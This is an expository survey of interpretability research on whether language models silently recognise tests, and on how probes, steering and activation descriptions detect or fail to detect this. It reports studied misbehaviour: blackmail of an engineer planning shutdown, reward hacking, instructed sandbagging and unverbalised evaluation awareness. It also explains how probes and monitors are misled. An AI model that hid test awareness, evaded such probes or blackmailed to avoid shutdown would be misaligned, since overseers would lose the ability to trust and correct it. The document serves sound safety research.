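Text is a weaker baseline for behaviour that the model leaves unsaid. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and this can change how they behave. Developers usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute that show why this count can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% of cases against 11.0%), but when testers asked afterwards whether the interaction was a test, Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often (45.5% against 12.5%).

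Probes might detect this silent recognition, but checking them requires knowing when the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to reveal it through a harmless sign:

1. They wrote about 164,000 fictional documents describing a family of AI models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested.
2. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents, so that it learned the habit.
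3. They trained it further on edited examples that kept the symbol in the answer but removed any discussion of tests from the reasoning.

The symbol then served as the label, and how often it appeared depended on what the model was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally, in 94% when the system prompt said the interaction was an evaluation, and in none when the prompt said it wasn't. On tasks where the model uses tools, though, the symbol stayed rare even when the model was told it was being evaluated. It also tracked the cues of an exam question, such as multiple-choice formatting, more closely than it tracked suspicion about why somebody was asking.

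The team tested ten linear probes, all built from the original Qwen model so that they contained no information about the symbol. Four were contrastive directions, each the difference between the mean activations on prompts that mention a test and on prompts that mention ordinary use. Three of these came from earlier work. The other six probes were trained on reasoning in which the original model had discussed being tested. The team also tried an activation oracle and a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into likely words so that those related to evaluation can be counted. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the symbol just before the model starts reasoning.

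| Test set | One contrastive direction | Best of ten probes | Best lens reading | Best oracle reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

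The four contrastive directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. The best probe scored 0.661, but this figure is generous because it comes from the best of ten probes at the best of several positions. The high scores on BBH mean little because prompts in that set start with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. The oracle's special training added little, since the same model without it reached a median of 0.580 when the researchers could again choose the best way to question it.

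Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably detect unspoken awareness. They fitted the probes on the original model and applied them to one they had trained further, so changes in the activations may account for some of the failure. The probes also had to predict the symbol before the model had reasoned about the question, when it may not yet have recognised a test. But probing later in the reasoning did not consistently improve the scores, which stayed between 0.37 and 0.65 on EvalAwareBench.

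A direction can change a behaviour even if its score does not predict when the behaviour will occur naturally. On EvalAwareBench, the contrastive direction in the table predicted the symbol no better than chance. But when the researchers added the direction to the model's activations, the symbol's rate rose from 12% to 56%, and when they subtracted it, the rate fell to 0.2%.

### Corroborating a reading without a behaviour to check

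Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, have also found unspoken suspicion in a model that nobody had trained to signal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied them to Claude Opus 4.6 during Anthropic's pre-release checks. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the example they show, Opus declined to blackmail the engineer and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

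To turn such descriptions into a measurement, the researchers generated one at each of 50 random tokens in every response. Another language model judged whether each description expressed awareness of a test, and one positive was enough to flag the whole response. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any awareness of a test. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

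The 5% line is only a rough boundary, because two flags in 50 sessions are compatible with a true rate above 10%, and sampling more tokens from each response could only raise the rates. No symbol or other behaviour could confirm any single reading, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the readings changed accordingly.

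The researchers first compared evaluations with real use and found more awareness of being tested on the evaluations, as expected if the readings track suspicion. But a description might also mention a test just because the text is formatted like one, even if the model suspects nothing. The researchers designed their judge to ignore descriptions that only mention the task's format or subject, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

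Claude also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The awareness readings stayed the same or fell in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Rewriting keeps the task fixed, so it is a better check than comparing evaluations with unrelated conversations, but it still changes the text along with any suspicion. It would help to have another model rate how test-like each version looks. If those ratings predicted the readings equally well, the autoencoder might only be describing the prompt.

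For the remaining check, the researchers altered the activations and left the text unchanged. They built a vector from the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. The increase is weak evidence, because the researchers had put the idea of a test into the activations that the autoencoder then described. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that the original readings depended at least partly on something the model represents in a similar way to being told about a test.

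The autoencoder's descriptions were more closely linked to behaviour in a simpler experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus for a random odd number, with a system prompt hinting that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model at one token of the prompt. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, so the description had picked out something that affected the model's answers. No comparable result shows that a description of suspicion in the blackmail test affected whether Opus chose blackmail.

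In the same blackmail test, Opus sometimes said that it suspected it was being tested, so the researchers could compare the autoencoder's readings with the model's written reasoning. The readings showed suspicion in fewer responses than the written reasoning did. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion, and even tokens right next to such passages had descriptions that didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes that it is in a test. A developer who trained a model to produce low readings would reward both an absence of suspicion and suspicion that the autoencoder missed.

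## Experiments that change the signal and watch the behaviour

Researchers can test whether a signal affects behaviour by adding a direction to the activations, which is known as steering, or by removing it.

### Adding and removing a direction

A typical steering experiment has four steps:

1. Find a direction v for the behaviour, usually by difference of means, and scale v to length 1.
2. Choose a layer and a strength α.
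3. Give the model new prompts, and at that layer replace each activation h with h + αv while the model writes.
4. Label the responses and compare how often the behaviour occurs at different values of α, including zero and negative ones.

Removal replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which sets the score along v to zero and leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged. For example, if h = (2, 0, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is 1.2. Steering with α = 3 adds 3v to h, which gives (3.8, 2.4, 1) and a score of 4.2. Removal gives (1.28, −0.96, 1) and a score of 0. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and removal tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

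Jalal-Kamali ran both tests on the clarifying questions that Llama-3.3-70B asks about mildly awkward requests. He built the direction from half of his 100 requests, at layer 40 of 80, and steered the model on the other half.

| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that got a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Activations at that layer have a median length of 12.1, so the strongest pushes were about as long as a typical activation. Even so, the responses stayed fluent and on topic.

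For the removal test, he deleted the direction at every layer, because later layers could otherwise write it back. The number of requests that got a question fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. When he repeated the test with the two halves swapped, it fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead gave 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of more than 80% of the responses, so small disturbances to the text don't explain the drop.

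Both tests suggest that the direction affects behaviour, but they don't show what it represents. His control with a much smaller model had already shown that much of the probe's accuracy comes from the requests themselves. If the direction represents how ambiguous a request is, adding it would produce clarifying questions and removing it would prevent them, as he found. In that case, training the model to lower this score might make it worse at recognising ambiguity as well as less likely to ask about it.

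### Personality traits and emotions

Researchers have used the same method for broader traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which are difference-of-means directions that an automated procedure builds using only a written description of a trait. Developers can use a persona vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait if fine-tuning has accidentally introduced it.

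In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations both predict and change its behaviour. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. To find each emotion's direction, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, since these could affect the scores for reasons unrelated to emotion.

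The researchers first tested the vectors on the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with the score for "blissful" while the model read about it, and at −0.74 with the score for "hostile". Steering with "blissful" on the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%.

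The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors and found a correlation of 0.85 between how well a vector's score predicted preferences and how much steering with that vector changed them. This is good evidence that a vector that predicts preferences can also be used to change them, but only for stated preferences between short descriptions.

They also tested blackmail, in a scenario similar to the one with the engineer's affair, and reward hacking, on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and one programming task, with each vector scaled to 5% of the activations' usual length.

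| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven programming tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% when the "desperate" signal was subtracted at 10% strength to about 70% when it was added at the same strength. The blackmail results come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

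The evidence from reading the signals is weaker here. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, "desperate" scored higher and "calm" lower on the versions that led to more blackmail. With so few prompts, other differences between them could explain the pattern. The "desperate" label is also uncertain. Stories about desperate characters tend to involve people running out of time and options, so the vector may represent that kind of situation as much as the emotion.

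Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, suggests that strengthening representations of calm could make models less likely to write code that cheats. Reading the model's text would not reliably show whether this had worked, because steering with "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed. That is a reason to look at internal signals. But in tests of how the model responds to pushback, adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. Training for a high "calm" score could therefore reduce blackmail but increase sycophancy.

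Sofroniew and colleagues are themselves wary of such training. They warn that suppressing all of a model's negative emotion representations might leave it unable to recognise concerning situations, and that penalising a model for displaying emotions could teach it to hide them.

### A direction that can be read but changes little

A probe can also detect a property well but barely change the model's behaviour when researchers steer with it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes in Llama-3.3-70B for whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. They built their preferred probe from pairs of examples that ask the model whether it is being evaluated, with the model answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. It separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a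 random direction and 0.584 for prompt length.

They then looked for an effect on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Llama answered 58.6% of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. The researchers measured how much of this 43-point gap each intervention recovered:

| Intervention | Share of the gap recovered | Resulting accuracy |
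|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probes | under 5% | under 18% |
| Steering with the best of 15 features from a sparse autoencoder | 25% | about 26% |
| Steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons | about 22% | about 25% |
| Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that this is real use | 83% | about 51% |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, which researchers then label. Steering with the best feature or the emoticon feature raised accuracy only to about 25%, which is what guessing would score on these four-option questions. Steering may have stopped the model from avoiding the right answers without restoring its use of the relevant knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues also say the features may only have added noise.

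They suggest that the probes failed because Llama doesn't use its representation of being tested when it sandbags on these questions. That is plausible, since the prompt told the model to underperform and it could comply without recognising a test. A model that sandbagged without being told to might depend on the representation much more.

The pushes may also have been too weak. Nguyen and colleagues normalised their directions and used strengths of 0.5 and 1, whereas Jalal-Kamali used strengths of 3 to 12 on the same model at a later layer. However, the emotion vectors had large effects in Claude at only 5% of the activations' length, so a weak push can still work.

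Donnelly and colleagues, by contrast, found that one of their directions for evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour but did not predict it. A direction that passes one of these tests, prediction or intervention, can therefore fail the other.

### Inputs on which steering works backwards

Most steering results are averages, which can hide a lot of variation between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 sets of two-answer questions about traits and behaviours. For each question, they plotted the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers at seven steering strengths and fitted a line. The slope of the line measures how well steering works on that question. A negative slope means that steering towards the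 behaviour makes the model less likely to choose the answer that matches it.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several sets they made up almost half. If the slope is 1 on 60 questions and −0.5 on the other 40, the average is 0.4, which looks like a modest success even though steering has the opposite of the intended effect on 40% of the questions.

Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. The researchers had balanced the examples so that the behaviour was equally often option A and option B, or "yes" and "no". Steering still worked better with one label than the other, and which label worked better depended on the behaviour. In a few sets, the label explained much of the variation between questions, but in many others most of the variation remained unexplained. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering at all, perhaps because the model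 doesn't represent them along a single direction.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for the causes in the same Llama model, using 36 sets of questions. A steering vector is the average of many differences, one per pair of examples. Braun measured how closely each difference aligned with that average. For example, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and both point in nearly that direction. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but neither points close to it. In question sets where the differences aligned more closely, steering had a larger effect and backfired on fewer questions.

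Steering also worked better where positive and negative examples were further apart along the vector. This agrees with the preference results in Claude, where the vectors that better predicted preferences also changed them more when used for steering. A developer can check both properties before steering to predict which behaviours will respond well, but not which individual inputs steering will fail on.

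Braun also wrote the training examples in seven formats. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall, so a developer can't conclude that a vector is the direction the model uses for the behaviour just because it steers well.

These failure rates come from older, fairly small models choosing between two answers, so they may not apply to current models writing open-ended answers. Measuring each input separately still makes sense for current models, because a training target that pushes behaviour the wrong way on a third of inputs could look good on average.

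### When less misconduct means less ability

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites earlier work in which strong steering could make a model's writing worse. A drop in bad behaviour under strong steering may therefore only mean that the model has become less capable.

In the blackmail scenario, adding the "angry" vector at low strength increased blackmail, but the rate peaked at 2.5% strength and then fell. The transcripts suggest that extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. At 10%, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage for blackmail. Subtracting "calm" at 10% often had the same result. Both cases would look like improvements if only blackmail were counted.

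At each steering strength, researchers should therefore measure performance on unrelated tasks as well as the target behaviour, and read some of the responses for new forms of misconduct. Jalal-Kamali's experiment is easier to interpret because the strongly steered responses were still relevant to the request.

### What a successful intervention proves

Successful steering proves that a direction can change behaviour on the tested prompts at the tested strength, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Adding a vector as large as the activation may produce a state that no ordinary prompt would, and the later layers' response to that state may be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

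Removal experiments give better evidence that the model normally uses a signal, because they delete only what the model had put there. But if behaviour doesn't change after removal, that doesn't rule out normal use, since the model may store the same information in other directions. This is why amnesic probing removes many directions at once.

A direction that reads a signal well is not necessarily good for changing behaviour. Marks and Tegmark's two truth directions classified statements about equally well, but one had almost six times the effect of the other. Jalal-Kamali compared a difference-of-means direction with one from a regularised regression, which penalises large weights. Their AUROCs on held-out requests were similar, at 0.89 and 0.96 on the two halves for the difference-of-means direction and 0.96 and 0.91 for the regression direction.

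However, the difference-of-means directions from the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82, while the regression directions had a similarity of only 0.29 (1 means that they point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). Probes can point in very different directions and still read the signal accurately, so training could push along whichever direction the probe happened to find.

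Before using a probe as a training target, a developer should steer the model with that probe's own weights, even if another direction for the same concept changes behaviour more. If subtracting the weights from the model's activations lowers the score but leaves behaviour unchanged, training could also lower the score without changing behaviour. The developer also needs evidence that the score predicts behaviour on new inputs. If the score doesn't reliably differ between good and bad responses, training would reward them almost at random.

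Even a direction that passes both tests could fail in training. Steering moves activations along one chosen direction while the model's weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights, so it can lower the score in many other ways.

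## How the wording of the prompt changes the score

To build a contrastive direction for evaluation awareness, a researcher writes some prompts that announce a test and others that describe ordinary use. Both kinds can be worded in many ways, and the method doesn't specify which wording to use. Wording also matters when the direction is applied, because the new text will be phrased differently from the prompts used to build it.

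### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Noël tested how much the researcher's choice of words affects the result. He wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, then combined them into all 36 possible pairs, using the same task text throughout. For each pair, he built a difference-of-means direction in each model.

He then scored all 36 directions on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. Following earlier studies, he reported the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 across layers, so an AUROC of 0.7 and one of 0.3 both give a score of 0.2. The score shows whether the two kinds of prompt can be told apart, but not which end of the direction means "test". A developer would need to know that to train on the direction.

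The table shows his results for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The three rows differ only in how they describe ordinary use. All of them describe a test as a session that human supervisors watch live.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a job for a user | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
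| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first wording would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, but the last wording would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15.

Correlations based on four models are unstable. The −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. Noël calculates that pure noise would still have an 83% chance of producing both signs under all six test descriptions. So he split the 400 prompts into random halves and measured each wording's trend separately on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using only half the prompts. The trend therefore depends on the wording and not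 just on which prompts he scored, although this check can't show that any trend would continue in a fifth model.

He again found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families. They ranged from −0.62 to +0.999 across six sizes of Qwen3, and from −0.84 to +0.995 across four sizes of OLMo-2, an open model family from another developer. Positive trends made up 67% of the pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2.

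### Two studies that reported opposite trends

These results bear on a disagreement between two earlier studies. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) scored 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the score rises in proportion to a fixed power of the number of parameters (a power law), and proposed using this relationship to forecast awareness in future models.

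Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no consistent relationship between model size and AUROC across families. In Gemma 2, the best layer's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2B to 0.660 at 9B and 0.586 at 27B. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.792 at 3B, fell to 0.690 at 7B and partly recovered at 14B and 32B. The best layer also seemed to move, from near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models to the first few layers in the 14B and 32B ones.

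Noël attributes the opposite signs to wording, because the correlations from both studies fall within the range his 36 pairs produced. This is weak evidence, since a range from −0.99 to +0.94 would include almost any result. The two studies also appear to have built their directions from the same 203 pairs of questions, taken from Nguyen and colleagues' earlier work. If so, the wording of those questions can't explain why the studies disagree.

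The choice of models is a likelier explanation. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because other researchers had reported that its training data included benchmark questions. Their appendix shows that the Qwen models did not follow the upward trend, much as Manek later found. Noël's experiment does show that either study could have reported a different trend if it had started from other prompts.

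Manek's data also cast doubt on the reason for leaving Qwen out. If contamination had inflated the small Qwen models' scores, it should have done so under any wording, but the small models outscored the large ones in 18 of his 36 pairs. He also tested for memorisation more directly. He gave each model the first 60% of a benchmark question and compared its continuation with the real one. The continuations had little in common with the originals in any model family.

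Noël reanalysed the data that both groups had released. For each of Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models, he estimated how much choosing the best layer had inflated the score and subtracted that amount. Scores still rose with model size, and the correlation fell only from +0.60 to +0.56. Changing the prompt's wording had reversed the trend in Qwen2.5, but he couldn't rerun these 15 models with other wordings to see whether the same would happen.

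The evidence does not support Manek's finding that the signal peaks at earlier layers in larger models. The AUROC is nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the data can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the examples, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in the worst case across 83%. The shift may still exist, but the position of the peak is too imprecise to show it.

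Manek also asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts came from a test or from ordinary use, and compared the answers with the probe results. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUROC of the 11 models, at 0.873, but 40% of its answers were unusable and only 50.8% of the rest were correct. Gemma 2 2B answered best, with 77.0% correct, and had a probe AUROC of 0.756. Calculated from his figures, the correlation between probe AUROC and the share of correct answers is about −0.09 across all 11 models. Probe scores therefore barely predict which models can tell a test from ordinary use when asked, at least with the one question he used.

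### How far apart the directions are

The directions also depend on the wording. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of wordings but different halves of the task texts, their cosine similarity was 0.9995. With different pairs of wordings, it averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Random directions in a space with this many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the directions from different wordings do have something in common. But only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all of them, while 40% was specific to the description of the test and 32% to the description of ordinary use.

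If a developer's training moves an activation 10 units against a direction built from one wording of a concept, the activation's score on a typical direction built from another wording of the same concept falls by only 3.7. The improvement would therefore look much smaller to someone who measured it with the other wording.

The figure of 0.9995 also shows why agreement between two halves of a dataset can be misleading. The task text was identical in both conditions, so it mostly cancelled out when Noël subtracted the averages, leaving the effect of the wording. A single task text gave almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.99. More examples of this kind make the direction more precise but don't make it represent the concept any better. The text of Manek's question pairs varies from one pair to the next, and a single pair gave a similarity of only 0.14.

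### How many wordings a comparison needs

A pupil's exam mark similarly depends on both the pupil and the questions the examiner happened to set. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among sources like these. In Noël's version, models replace the pupils, and wordings and scored prompts replace the questions.

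A wording that lowers every model's score by the same amount does no harm to a comparison, because the ranking stays the same. The trouble comes from interactions, where a wording raises one model's score and lowers another's. The generalizability coefficient measures how much of the variation that affects the ranking comes from the models themselves:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

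Here σ²(m) is the variance between models, σ²(mw) the variance from interactions between model and wording, σ²(mi) the variance from interactions between model and scored items, and σ²(res) the remaining variance. The researcher averages over k wordings and n blocks of items. A coefficient of 1 means that new wordings and items would give the same ranking, and a coefficient near 0 means that the ranking gives almost no information about the models.

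Suppose the four variances are 1, 2, 0.2 and 0.8 (invented numbers) and there are four blocks of items. With one wording, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 2 + 0.05 + 0.2) = 0.31. Adding more items could raise it to at most 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, because more items don't reduce the interaction with wording.

To reach 0.80, a conventional standard, the three error terms can total at most 0.25. The item term is 0.05, which leaves 0.20 for the two terms that shrink as wordings are added. With k wordings, those two terms total (2 + 0.8/4)/k, or 2.2/k, so the researcher needs 11 wordings.

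The real figures for Qwen2.5 are far worse. Differences between the models scored accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The coefficient was 0.018 with a single wording, and would rise to 0.021 with unlimited items and to 0.541 with unlimited wordings.

The two limits fit the equation. If the variance between models is set to 1, a limit of 0.021 implies that the variance of the interaction between model and wording is about 47, since 1/(1 + 47) = 0.021. Noël reports that this is 13.4 times the variance of the interaction between model and items, which is therefore about 3.5. He used four blocks of items, so with unlimited wordings the coefficient should be 1/(1 + 3.5/4) = 0.53, which matches his 0.541 apart from rounding.

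On these figures, no number of wordings would reach 0.80 with four blocks of items, because the interaction with items alone exceeds the permitted error. The four models are too similar. Their scores averaged over all the wordings differ by at most 0.023, while their published scores differ by 0.102. If the true differences were as large as the published ones, about nine wordings would be enough. In OLMo-2, where the models differ more, ten would be enough based on the measured variances. If the analysis treats the two halves of each pair as separate choices, the requirement rises to 56 descriptions of a test, by Noël's estimate.

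A published score can also depend on unstated choices in the scoring program. Noël wrote 12 versions of the program, all consistent with the published description of the method, that differed in details such as which layers to include and how to treat blank tokens. When he added the choice of version to the analysis, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point in his project, a change in how a file marked the ends of lines reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues had noticed a similar effect when GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

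Measurements of behaviour have the same weakness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculates a coefficient of 0.25 for the safety scores of five models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools). The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88 because there are so few models. Measuring behaviour instead of using probes would therefore not be enough to make a comparison between models reliable.

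### What surface features can explain

A score could be stable across wordings and still measure the wrong thing. In the set of 400 scored prompts, the tests are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" and "would" for the tests and "write" and "me" for the ordinary prompts. Noël trained this classifier on labelled prompts from the same set, which gave it an advantage over the probes. But its success means that a direction sensitive to almost any aspect of format could score well.

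To see how well, Noël adapted the control task described earlier to untrained directions. Manek's direction is the average of the differences between the two versions of each question. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each difference before averaging, so that the result could no longer represent being tested. He then compared the scores of these scrambled directions with the published scores for four Qwen2.5 models, using each of the two prompt layouts in Manek's released code.

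The scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. No model scored at least two standard deviations above them with both layouts, though one did with one layout and two others did with the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the scrambled average with either layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its purpose by building all four combinations of the two. The first two were benchmark questions and casual user requests. For the third, a language model rewrote user requests as benchmark questions. For the fourth, the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark stood in for casually worded tests. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B labelled each kind of prompt as a test.

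| Kind of prompt | Probe trained on the two obvious kinds | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casually worded test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Training on the usual kind of data produced a detector of benchmark formatting. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the typical benchmark prompts and the typical user requests. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the detector still labelled the user requests as ordinary use when they were rewritten in formal academic language without the benchmark layout.

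*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the probe trained on all four kinds as recovering a genuine signal of context. That may be right, but every test prompt came from the same sources as the training data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. Neither probe labelled any prompt from HarmBench or AdvBench as a test, although both are well-known collections of test prompts. Their prompts are alarming but read like ordinary requests, so perhaps the model doesn't recognise them as tests either. A fairer trial would use casually worded tests from a source outside the probe's training data.

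The effect of format may also depend on the model's size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that when models explain why a prompt looks like a test, those under 5B parameters mostly cite formatting and artificial details, while those of around 12B cite them less.

Noël's study is a single-author preprint, and its main figures come from four models of at most 7B parameters in one family. He wrote the 36 pairs himself, so they may vary more or less than the wordings other researchers would choose. The share of variance due to the model rose from 0.8% in Qwen2.5 to 13.1% in OLMo-2, so the exact figures don't carry over to other families, although wording interacted strongly with the model in every family he tried. His experiments on wording also cover only one concept. He repeated the scrambled-direction test for refusal,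 and across the two concepts only 3 of 11 results beat the scrambled-direction baseline by two standard deviations. The study shows that this kind of score is poor evidence about whether models recognise tests, but it doesn't show whether they do.

### Harmfulness probes and phrasing

Probes for other properties also respond to phrasing. *False Sense of Security*, which reported the collapse of harmfulness probes on new datasets, also looked for the cause. The researchers had GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", and then rephrase the innocent requests. A probe that detected harm should classify both the innocent requests and their rephrasings as harmless.

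| Model | Accuracy on the original data | Innocent versions, same phrasing | Innocent versions, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

These figures are for HarmBench. The probes flagged most of the innocent requests until somebody rephrased them, so the probes were responding mainly to how harmful requests are phrased in these datasets. They also responded to individual words, with a false-positive rate between 40% and 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that counted words and short phrases was almost as accurate as the probes on the original data, scoring above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

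The training data made this result likely. The harmless examples came from general collections of instructions and questions, so they included no innocent requests phrased like harmful ones. The obvious remedy is to add such requests to the training data, which worked for Devbunova's probe on the sources she tested.

### Truth probes under paraphrase

Truth and honesty probes have failed in similar ways. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction on reworded versions of 106 held-out questions. In all five models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 on the original wording to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing individual words lowered it about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If phrasing were the whole explanation, heavier rewording should probably have lowered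 it more.

In these cases the probe stayed the same while the text changed, so the model might still have represented truth in a way the probe couldn't detect. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ruled out this explanation by training new probes on each altered version of the text. They added typos and stray punctuation, put clauses in an unusual order and translated statements into French and Spanish. On simple true and false statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it more than the text's predictability would suggest. The probes degraded about as fast on questions the model answered correctly, so the failures weren't limited to facts it didn't know.

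Separation between true and false also varied by subject, holding up fairly well in sociology and marketing but dropping sharply in world history. Negation did not harm the more flexible of the two kinds of probe that Haller and colleagues trained. This suggests that the earlier failures on sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" came from the old probes and that the model's activations still separated true from false. As the researchers acknowledge, users rarely write with scrambled clauses, so natural paraphrases might do less damage than some of the study's alterations.

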